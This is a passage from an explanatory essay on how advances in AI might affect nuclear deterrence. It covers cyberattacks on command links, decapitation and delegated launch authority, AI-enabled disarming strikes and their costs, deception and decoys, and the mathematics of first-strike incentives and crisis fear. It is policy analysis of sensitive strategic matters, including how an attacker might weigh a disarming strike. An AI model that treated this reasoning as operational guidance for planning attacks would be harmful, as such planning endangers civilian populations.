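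None of this shows that AI has broken, or could break, a nuclear command system. Neither the companies nor the agencies mentioned nuclear systems, and command networks may not use the affected algorithms. American crews also check orders against sealed codes distributed in advance, so breaking the encryption on one link would not by itself let an outsider forge an order. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies have since confirmed weaknesses in some modern encryption, so that report is now less reassuring.

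However, the findings make past security a poorer guide to the future. Software that has withstood years of expert scrutiny may contain a flaw that AI can find in a day. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI will find weaknesses in military networks faster than anyone can repair them, so armed forces will have to learn to operate with intruders inside their networks. A nuclear command system is probably better protected than most military networks, but a lack of known break-ins is no longer much evidence that it is secure.

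### Why an attacker could not rely on a cyberattack

Nuclear command systems have several independent links, and an attacker has to disable nearly all of them. If there are six links and the attacker has an even chance of disabling each, its chance of disabling all six is about 1.6 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that it has found a flaw common to all six, its overall chance of success rises to about 11 per cent. Winter-Levy says that countries guard against shared flaws by using different frequencies and software. AI would be most dangerous if it found a weakness that the supposedly independent links shared.

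Many components of American nuclear command systems are analogue or predate modern networks, which protects them from some kinds of cyberattack. The United States is now replacing them with digital equipment that is faster and easier to connect. Hays warns that this creates new weaknesses, especially where old and new components meet.

Defenders could also use AI to search their own code for flaws, notice unusual activity and send messages by another route when a link fails. In an open letter in August, technology companies said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, but they also predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on how quickly a country can repair the flaws it finds. An armed force can't update the software on a submarine at sea as easily as a company updates a website, and a poor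 country may not have access to the best models.

Even a very capable attacker would struggle to know whether its attack would work. It can't test the attack on the real command system, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have to build a copy from incomplete intelligence and practise on that. Suppose the attack works 95 per cent of the time on the copy, but there is a 25 per cent chance that the copy differs from the real system in a way that would make the attack fail. The chance of success is then about 71 per cent, and practising more on the same copy can't raise it above 75 per cent.

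The attacker would also probably have to break in long before a war and stay hidden. Each month would give the defender another chance to find the intrusion or replace the equipment it depends on. Winter-Levy warns that discovery could start a spiral of escalation. A government would therefore be reckless to rely on a cyberattack alone to protect its cities from retaliation. It might still use one to improve the odds of a first strike it was already considering for other reasons.

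### Retaliation without the capital

Some countries have arranged for retaliation even if decapitation succeeds. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the submarine's commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. He needs no message from outside, so destroying London's communications would not protect an attacker from retaliation. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar instructions.

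The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership. By most descriptions, leaders had to activate it in a crisis, and duty officers in a protected bunker would then have made the final decision, although popular accounts often call it a doomsday machine. An attacker planning a decapitation strike on Russia would also have to disable Perimeter, without knowing exactly how it works.

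Leaders can also delegate authority in advance. If American ground command centres stop working, a senior officer aboard a command aircraft can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. The attacker would then have to disable a large, moving aircraft, although it needs fuel and somewhere to land.

All these arrangements make decapitation less rewarding, but they require leaders to give up some control. A submarine commander who can fire without a code from the capital could fire by mistake, for example if he took a long silence to mean his country had been destroyed. The arrangements also offer less protection against delay, because the crew of a mobile launcher might not survive the days that a commander at sea can take to decide what has happened.

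### Small countries with few links

Most small nuclear powers have far fewer systems than America's 150. If a leader had two links instead of six, and an attacker had the same even chance of disabling each, the attacker would cut the leader off one time in four instead of once in 64. A poor country may have some protection if it relies on buried cables and trusted messengers, which foreign hackers can't easily reach, though bombs can cut cables and messengers are slow.

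Pakistan's command system needs to work for longer than Britain's because Pakistani leaders would have to send separate orders to fit the stored warheads, disperse the launchers and fire. Each order gives an attacker another chance to interfere.

Another weakness for North Korea is that Kim Jong Un alone controls its nuclear forces, and South Korea threatens to target him. To offset this, the North's 2022 law orders an automatic strike if the command system is in danger. The law refers to a plan decided in advance, so "automatic" probably means that officers have standing orders, not that a machine would launch the missiles.

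If South Korea and the United States believe that officers would obey those orders, they have less reason to try decapitation. But the officers would have to recognise an attack correctly, perhaps when both links to Pyongyang were silent and they could not find out why. The law also does not specify how much danger is enough to trigger a launch, or whether a cyberattack counts. An intrusion meant to prevent retaliation could therefore lead officers to launch.

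### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

An attacker can also damage a nuclear command system without meaning to, because nuclear and conventional forces often depend on the same satellites, radars and communications. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, examined this problem, which he and others call entanglement, in a 2018 article. If one side attacks these shared systems to win a conventional war, the other may mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

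The AEHF satellites would carry American nuclear orders, but Hays says that in practice they mostly carry conventional messages. In a war over Taiwan, China might jam or destroy them to hinder the US Navy. American commanders would then lose one of their links to the nuclear forces and would have to guess whether China had intended that.

Cyber operations are hard to interpret because an intruder only gathering intelligence may look the same as one preparing to shut a network down. The intruder may also not know that the network has a nuclear role. AI could make unwitting intrusions into nuclear systems more common if it allowed governments to break into many more systems than their officials could study carefully.

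Researchers disagree about how leaders would react. Some think entanglement makes both sides more careful, because each knows that an attack on shared systems might escalate. Others think it could lead to a nuclear war neither side intended. Schneider (2026) says in the *Texas National Security Review* that far too much of this literature relies on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber operations can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond.

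India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025 give some support to the more optimistic view, because the fighting stayed conventional even though some of the bases may have nuclear missions. But Pakistani officers could see which bases India had hit and that the warheads were conventional. Officers who found an intruder in their command network during a crisis would know much less about what the enemy had done or was about to do.

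## Would a large lead in AI overturn deterrence?

None of the methods described so far seems able to disarm a nuclear power by itself. But a country far ahead in AI might improve all of them at once, faster than its rivals could respond. Writers on AI call such a position a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be enough and that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

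### From cheap engineering to a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how an AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible. The attacker has to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. Its leaders also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks such a strike has always been physically possible, but that no country has been able to afford enough satellites, drones, accurate missiles and interceptors to carry it out.

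He then argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He does not assume superhuman AI or better robots. AI agents would do most of the design, programming, paperwork and coordination, while human engineers ran experiments and met customers. Only the leader's costs would fall this far, because its rivals would have weaker AI.

Cheaper hardware would change the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that adds 100 missiles spends $100 million and forces its rival to spend $1 billion. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival can answer the same 100 missiles for $10 million. It could even fire ten interceptors at each missile and spend no more than the missiles cost. A country that feels vulnerable usually adds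 weapons, but doing so would then exhaust the weaker side first.

The leader could use its savings to build several huge systems at once. These include satellites to search for submarines and launchers and, in Pimpale's longer study, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would be ready to strike in two to five years. Interceptors are essential because every other part of the attack will probably miss something.

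### How far could costs fall?

Pimpale's example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, which is much more than he forecasts. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so the two sides would break even only if every interceptor hit and no missile released decoys.

Even after the hundredfold fall, interceptors in orbit would cost more than the missiles they counter. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's model, countering each Chinese missile takes nearly 250 interceptors, because most are out of range at any moment. At $100,000 per interceptor, countering one more $1 million missile would cost about $25 million. A rich country could still afford that against a small arsenal, since countering 50 such missiles would cost only about $1.25 billion. Cheap interceptors would therefore threaten a poor country's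 arsenal long before they made it pointless for China to build more missiles.

Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that costs could fall tenfold. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching their products takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

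Pimpale's partial answer is that much of a component's price also pays for engineering. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. AI could lower that cost per unit, and so could a large order. Metal, fuel, test sites and skilled technicians would not become cheaper in the same way. Pimpale also cites an index that ranks aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, but real estate scores about the same, and a score at that level is no reason to expect prices in either industry to fall by 90%.

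Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose engineers need six years to design and analyze a new interceptor, then four more to flight-test it and build the factory. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the project would still take four years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Pimpale accepts that it applies. He also admits that making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors depends on manufacturing knowledge that workers learn by practice and seldom write down. Better robots, which he leaves out of his analysis, might ease these limits.

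Rivals would also have time to react, since they could see the interceptors being deployed. The leader would have to choose between a secret programme, which preserves surprise but can't include a large visible defence, and a public one, which gives rivals years to respond. Pimpale thinks a public programme could still work because the leader would answer each countermeasure faster than its rivals could invent the next. This argument is more convincing when rivals have to invent something new, such as a better decoy, than when they can just dig more tunnels.

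Alliances make it harder to disarm a rival. If China had the lead in AI and wanted to disarm the United States, it might also have to find the British and French submarines at sea, because both countries have promised to treat an attack on one NATO member as an attack on all.

Pimpale's argument shows that cost protects an arsenal, especially a small one, less than many people assume. It doesn't establish that costs will fall tenfold, or that submarines leave enough of a trace for cheap satellites to find. Pimpale acknowledges that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable.

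### Why deterrence may survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs*, expect nuclear deterrence to survive in most cases. They gave their reasons in an 80,000 Hours interview in late 2025, before Pimpale published his argument.

Their main reason is that a disarming strike has many parts that must all work at the same time and on the first attempt. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's submarines, and the same chance of complete success against its mobile launchers, its silos and its command system. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding against all four, which leaves almost a one in five chance that something survives. Missile defence would improve the odds, but the attacker could not test it in advance against the real retaliation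 either.

The defender can often respond with simple measures such as netting, decoys and faster launchers. Winter-Levy points out that countries do not need to be at the technological frontier to use them. Such measures work better on land than at sea, since a poor country has no similarly cheap way to quiet a noisy submarine.

Lalwani adds that a government might not believe its own AI. She imagines someone telling the president that a system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order a strike on that basis, the president would have to believe that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure. The only way to test this fully would be to launch the strike, which would involve hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

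Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly because they have to test it, train people and rewrite their plans. Winter-Levy expects these delays to remain even if the technical problems are solved overnight. However, he and Lalwani treat a "fast takeoff" as the main exception to their conclusion. AI would then go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, which they say could change the calculation for nuclear deterrence.

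### Which side would adapt faster?

Winter-Levy's test is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. If it does, the country is vulnerable until it adapts.

Suppose the leader takes time *a* to build a new capability. Its rival notices at time *d* after the project began, and then needs time *r* to put a remedy in place. The window lasts for

*d* + *r* − *a*.

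If the result is zero or less, the remedy is ready in time and no window opens. The examples in the table are invented, though the building times are close to Pimpale's estimates.

| Leader's new capability | Rival's remedy | Time to build (*a*) | Rival notices after (*d*) | Remedy takes (*r*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that find launchers | Mesh over roads | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months | None |
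| Satellites that find submarines, if these prove possible | New class of submarine | 2 years | 6 months | 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing data | Decoys and new routes | 3 months | 2 years | 3 months | 2 years |

The software example is the most troubling for a country that relies on seeing a threat coming. A rival can watch satellites being launched, but better software might find missile launchers in pictures and radio signals the United States already collects. Winter-Levy warns that other countries might not know about such a breakthrough. Their launchers would be as exposed as before the remedy, while their leaders still believed they had a secure second strike.

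The leader would find it hard to exploit a window of vulnerability even if its rival hadn't noticed it. The leader would know which weapons its software had found, but not whether it had missed any. It could check some of the results in other ways, such as with spies or drones, but each check would risk alerting the rival. If the rival then changed its routes for any reason, the window might close without the leader realising.

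Replacing weapons takes far longer than changing how crews use them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as keeping two clocks in step, one for weapons programmes and the other for science. The three work at or with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and worry that AI will speed up only the science clock. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects the class to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

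They use protein structure prediction to show how far AI can disrupt a forecast. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Submarine designers who assume steady progress in detection could be similarly surprised by a sudden advance halfway through a vessel's life.

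Protein prediction suited AI well because researchers had many known structures to train on and could check the answers. Generous and colleagues believe that solutions to some military problems are also easy to check, including new ways to identify undersea vehicles. But a navy can easily check a detection method only against submarines it has already recorded, and its enemy may have since changed how its submarines sound. The argument from long timelines also applies better to hardware than to tactics, because a submarine that takes eleven years to build can move to a different patrol area in days.

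Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing weapons will always be enough. They prefer to prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They concede that this might set off an arms race. The United States can afford such variety, but for Pakistan or North Korea, even one new kind of delivery system is a major national project.

### AI can help to hide weapons too

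In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that better AI need not favour the searcher. He gives two reasons why more data may not reveal where every weapon is. Lin (2025) explains both in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

One problem is that the data may be false, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted the evidence. Analysts need some theory of which reports to trust, and they can't derive it from the reports alone, because the reports are what they doubt. If the theory is wrong, collecting more reports may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

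The other reason is that some search problems may take too long to compute. Suppose three sets of satellite images each show the same 20 identical launchers. There are about 6 × 10^36 ways to join the sightings into 20 tracks, one for each launcher. A computer doesn't have to try them all, because it can discard any track that would require a launcher to drive at 500 km/h. But with three or more sets of images, no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. Each extra set adds evidence but also multiplies the number of combinations.

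Lin identifies two limits to this argument. First, it applies to the worst cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier, though a clever opponent would try to create the worst cases deliberately. Second, an approximate answer can take far less computing than the best one. A position within a few kilometres might be good enough for a nuclear attack on a launcher, but an approximation that left out one launcher would not be. Computational difficulty therefore gives a small arsenal some protection but doesn't guarantee its survival.

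Geist's argument about deception is stronger. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe in *Military Deception* how a pair of neural networks can learn to make convincing fakes. One network produces the fakes, the other tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. A country could use this method to imitate the radar or heat signature of a missile launcher. It could also add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic so that the enemy's software would dismiss real messages as fake.

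Geist and Blumenthal call automated systems for planning such deception "fog of war machines". An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that these machines might direct underwater drones that change their signatures to resemble a missile submarine's. It may be enough to make the enemy's picture of the situation too confusing for any commander to trust, without making the enemy believe one false story.

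A country hiding its weapons has an advantage over the country searching for them. It knows where they are and what they look like to a sensor, so it can test countermeasures on its own forces, while the searcher has to learn from whatever data it can collect. Geist argues that AI would be most useful to the hider, for developing and deploying such countermeasures.

A very large lead would test that claim, because the hider's advantage is in information, not AI. If the laggard's fakes came from a model several years old, the leader's software might recognise most of them. The laggard would also have to guess which sensors it needed to fool. But the leader would still have to identify nearly all the decoys and all the real weapons, and see through any tricks the laggard had saved for a war. Deception is probably the best use of a weaker country's limited AI.

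### How fast is AI research moving?

Both sides' forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress, which appears to have quickened in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

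Part of this may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nonetheless says that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

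AI already does a substantial part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the work of the company's own coding agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed about three-quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running finished models.

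These results make Pimpale's assumption about automated software and design work by the mid-2030s look reasonable, and perhaps cautious. But they do not measure how quickly a company can build an interceptor factory. A country with highly advanced software in 2028 could still be waiting for its satellites in 2031.

They also do not show how far ahead one country will be. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months. If AI research became ten times faster, seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at the old pace. But if China stayed seven months behind, it would have the same AI long before the United States could build a large missile defence. The American lead would have to grow to years, perhaps because better AI helped to make still better AI. Seven months might be enough, however, to use new software to find launchers.

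Small nuclear powers face a much wider gap in AI. Pimpale thinks none of them has a strong AI industry, so their protection depends more on cheap countermeasures, foreign models and an ally's help than on catching up.

### Would a leader use such a capability?

The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the monopoly. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

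American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is encouraging, but the United States could not have won a war easily. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by advancing into western Europe. A country that believed it could remove a nuclear threat in an hour would be more tempted to strike. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States might have been sorely tempted to do so if it had acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, the United States deployed these missiles slowly enough for the Soviet Union to adapt.

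*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes early American nuclear policy as an effort to lock in the lead, partly by building up the stockpile. Aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test that ended the American monopoly, but the Modern War Institute article recounts that some senior officials did not believe the evidence, or did not want to. Advances in AI would leave no such debris, so governments might misjudge when a lead began and when it ended.

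The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable even when it would bring a military advantage. Pimpale expects accurate nuclear weapons to weaken this taboo. He estimates that a disarming strike with accurate, low-yield warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he considers well within the range of wars that countries are willing to start.

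But the nuclear taboo is only partly about the number of deaths. Since 1945, governments have fought wars that killed hundreds of thousands of people without using nuclear weapons. Leaders would also have to consider what would happen if the strike failed. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the target retaliated with ten warheads, each killing half a million people, the expected number of deaths in the attacker's own country would be 250,000, several times what the strike was supposed to cause.

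Accuracy might also let an attacker get around the taboo by using fewer nuclear weapons. Torpedoes can sink submarines, and conventional missiles can destroy launchers if they hit them. Leaders who would never order a nuclear first strike might approve a largely conventional one, although the victim would have the same reason to retaliate.

The leader might prefer to threaten a strike rather than carry one out. Pimpale suggests that a rival facing certain defeat might give in, which would spare both countries a war. However, the leader would find it difficult to prove that it could carry out the threat. The rival could treat an unproven claim as a bluff, but if the leader showed that it could follow the rival's submarines, the rival would learn what it needed to change.

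### Power without a first strike

A country with a large AI lead may not need to disarm its nuclear-armed opponents. It could instead grow much richer and build an overwhelming conventional force. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the possibility that a leader in artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human intellectual work) would prevail militarily, checked mainly by the threat of nuclear retaliation.

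*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this check only delays the leader. The leader could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It could also carry out deniable attacks on the rival's industry, or use AI to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay acknowledges that nobody can be sure which demand would trigger a nuclear war. If each demand carried an independent 3 per cent risk of one, 20 demands would carry a combined risk of about 46 per cent. Persuasion might also fail if the rival's leaders had trustworthy AI advisers of their own.

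According to the essay, China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use the time to improve its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and might decline as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overpower or outlast, since they have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for food and coal.

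Winter-Levy doubts that wealth is so decisive. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but have been unable to make it give up anything it values highly. It is hard to see why a ten-thousandfold advantage would succeed. He also points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost to opponents without nuclear weapons despite its complete technological superiority.

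The Soviet collapse shows that a large arsenal cannot save a government from every danger, but North Korea may not follow the same course. Soviet leaders were trying to keep up with a richer rival, and then to reform, whereas North Korea's leaders have accepted extreme poverty to keep their weapons and their hold on power. A small arsenal can protect a government from invasion while doing little to preserve its trade, influence or share of the world's wealth.

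AI might also change what counts as unacceptable damage. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* commented that an AI-run economy could spread out its computers and restore lost systems from backups, so its owner might fear retaliation less. The essay's author replied that a democratic government would still need to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. Automation could reduce the economic part of *L* in the inequality *G* > *p* × *L* without making the people in the cities any easier to replace. A dictator who no longer needed those people as workers or soldiers might value their lives less.

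## Could fear of AI make nuclear crises more dangerous?

A country can frighten its rival without being able to disarm it. Leaders who suspect that their weapons would not survive an attack cannot test this, so in a crisis they have to act on what they believe. In an early RAND Corporation study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) argued that AI could therefore make crises more dangerous long before it could find every missile.

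The study drew on three workshops in 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. The participants disagreed about whether AI would be able to track mobile launchers. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it would. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that produce convincing fakes, thought countries would be able to fool the software. Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked, because a government facing it would have reason to panic and would still have weapons to use.

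The fear can also spread to countries that are not the intended targets. The United States wants to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power such as North Korea, but Russia and China worry that the same technology could eventually threaten them. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as evidence that a weapon can start an arms race even if it does not work.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the next 15 years to be "intrinsically more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so", whatever policies the United States adopts. His main example is again the tracking of moving targets. He compares it to car insurers' phone apps, which can tell from a car's movements whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But customers willingly install the app to get a discount, while a missile crew will try to leave no trail. The comparison helps explain why officials are worried, but it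 is weaker evidence that the tracking works. Bracken also says that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or counter it. That would shorten any period of real vulnerability, but it could also give leaders something new to fear every few years.

### How big a prize would justify an attack?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. The paper is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses nuclear deterrence as a comparison. The threshold is

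V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys everything the victim could retaliate with, *D* is the harm the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* is the cost of the strike itself. V* is the prize value at which the attacker breaks even. The formula resembles the earlier inequality *G* > *p* × *L*, except that the attacker now wins the prize only if the strike succeeds.

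Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth 102, more than the disaster the attacker is risking. At 90 per cent, the prize has to be worth only about 12, and at 99 per cent about 2. That last improvement of nine percentage points makes a first strike worthwhile for a prize about one-sixth the size.

An attacker can only estimate π, and may get it wrong. If its software estimates 99 per cent when the true figure is 50 per cent, the attacker might strike for a prize of 5 and lose 48.5 on average. The formula also treats a strike as either a complete success or a failure, but a real one might leave the victim with two missiles or twenty.

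### The fear of being attacked first

Tan's formula assumes that a country which waits loses nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considered what happens when waiting is dangerous too. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

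We can add this fear to the formula. If a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will strike first, and such a strike would cost it *K*, the threshold becomes

V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D* − *qK*) / π.

The table uses the same values as before and sets *K* at 100. "None" means the government would do better to attack even if its only gain were safety.

| Believed chance that the rival will strike first | Prize needed if π = 0.5 | If π = 0.9 | If π = 0.99 |
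|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 12 | 2 |
| 5% | 92 | 7 | None |
| 10% | 82 | 1 | None |
| 20% | 62 | None | None |

Even a strong suspicion hardly matters when a first strike is unlikely to succeed, but if success is very likely, a suspicion of 5 per cent is enough to start a war that neither side wanted.

Each side's suspicion also depends on the other's. Suppose both governments begin with a suspicion of 4 per cent, and each then adds half of whatever suspicion it thinks the other has. They will both end up at 8 per cent. If each adds four-fifths instead of half, they will end up at 20 per cent. Better counterforce weapons could therefore raise the risk of an attack in two ways, by lowering the level of suspicion that would trigger one and by making each government react more strongly to the other's suspicion. These numbers are invented, and real leaders may ignore a small suspicion.

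Fear affects the two sides differently when one has a small arsenal. North Korea has practically no chance of disarming the United States, so its threshold for attempting a disarming strike is extremely high. It is more likely to respond to fear by changing how it handles its weapons. But some of those changes would make the United States more afraid of a North Korean attack, and the United States might well have a high chance of disarming North Korea.

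### What a frightened government might do

Building more warheads is probably the least dangerous response in a crisis, because a larger force is harder to destroy. Its main drawback is an arms race. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, explain that the United States officially aims its nuclear weapons only at military targets, so every new Chinese silo gives its planners another target. If the planners assigned two warheads to each of about 350 new Chinese missiles, they would need 700 more warheads that could still be fired after a first strike. Lieber and Press expected that if the United States kept this policy, it would put one or two thousand stored warheads back on its missiles, and China and Russia would feel pressure to respond. They suggest that the United States should instead be willing to threaten cities in reply to an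 attack on its own. A threat to hit cities with 100 warheads might require an arsenal of only 1,000.

Some new weapons make crises more dangerous. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its largest silo missiles and rely on mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think that worries about American tracking of the launchers helped persuade Russia to drop this plan and develop a new silo missile, the Sarmat. A single hit on a silo could destroy all of a Sarmat's warheads, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to fire the missiles before an attack arrived. Russia has tried to reduce this danger with Mozyr, a defensive system meant to make incoming warheads explode a little way from the silo.

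Under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm could trigger a nuclear launch. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real, and a sensible officer will suspect the equipment. Now suppose that fear of American AI, even if groundless, has convinced the officer that the chance of an attack is one in 100. The same alarm will then seem about 91 per cent likely to be real.

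In September 1983, the year of Andropov's warning about a surprise attack, a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction and reported that instead. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Horowitz also describes how AI might push countries towards launch on warning by speeding up conventional war, because leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons.

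The United States can launch on warning, but Lieber and Press explain that it designs its forces to "ride out" an attack and then retaliate. Riding out an attack takes spare weapons and robust communications, which poor countries struggle to afford. Pakistan and North Korea also have no known early-warning satellites, so they are more likely to disperse their weapons early, delegate the authority to fire them or use them first.

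Dispersing launchers protects them, but Bracken has warned that it can look like preparation for war. A country that wanted the option of a disarming strike would move weapons close to its opponent's borders, because fewer would be needed from there. By Geist and Lohn's calculations, covering a single launcher would take three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. The opponent would see the weapons arrive and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker might also have only minutes in which to strike, which would put its leaders under pressure to do so.

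Delegating launch authority protects against decapitation, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Suppose 20 commanders can each fire without further orders, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of doing so by mistake. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 6 per cent. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but apparently rejected it.

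A small country might also use a few nuclear weapons before it lost them, for example against a port or air base, hoping to shock its enemy into stopping. Lieber and Press think the best way to deter such an attack is probably to threaten a disarming strike in return. That threat might discourage the first nuclear shot, but it would also give the country a reason to fire all its weapons if it decided to fire any.

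Finally, the weaker side can attack the sensors. When policymakers at Geist and Lohn's last workshop were asked how they would defeat an AI tracking system, they suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI. Destroying a few satellites kills nobody and might hide dozens of launchers. But if the satellites also relay nuclear orders or detect missile launches, their loss could look like the start of a first strike.

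### Is fear behind China's build-up?

China is the best test of whether nuclear powers act differently when they fear they are vulnerable. Its stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, and Lieber and Press cite a 2022 Pentagon projection that it will reach at least 1,500 warheads by 2035.

Much of what China has built is what a frightened government would want. Its early-warning satellites make it possible to launch before an attack arrives, and attacking its hundreds of silos would use up a large share of American warheads. Silos make more sense for a government that fears its mobile launchers will become easy to find than for one worried only about accurate missiles. Russia made a similar choice with the Sarmat. In 2018 Geist and Lohn reported that Russia and China both seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. In a 2023 article in *International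 Security*, Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan also found growing concern in Chinese writings about American counterforce weapons and missile defences.

The size of the build-up doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Chinese planners expect a first strike to destroy 90 per cent of their warheads and missile defences to stop half of the rest. If they want 50 to arrive, they need 1,000, which is what the Pentagon expects China to have by 2030. If they want only Bundy's ten to arrive, they need 200, fewer than China had before the build-up began. Planners with the same fear could therefore justify either arsenal, depending on how much damage they think is enough.

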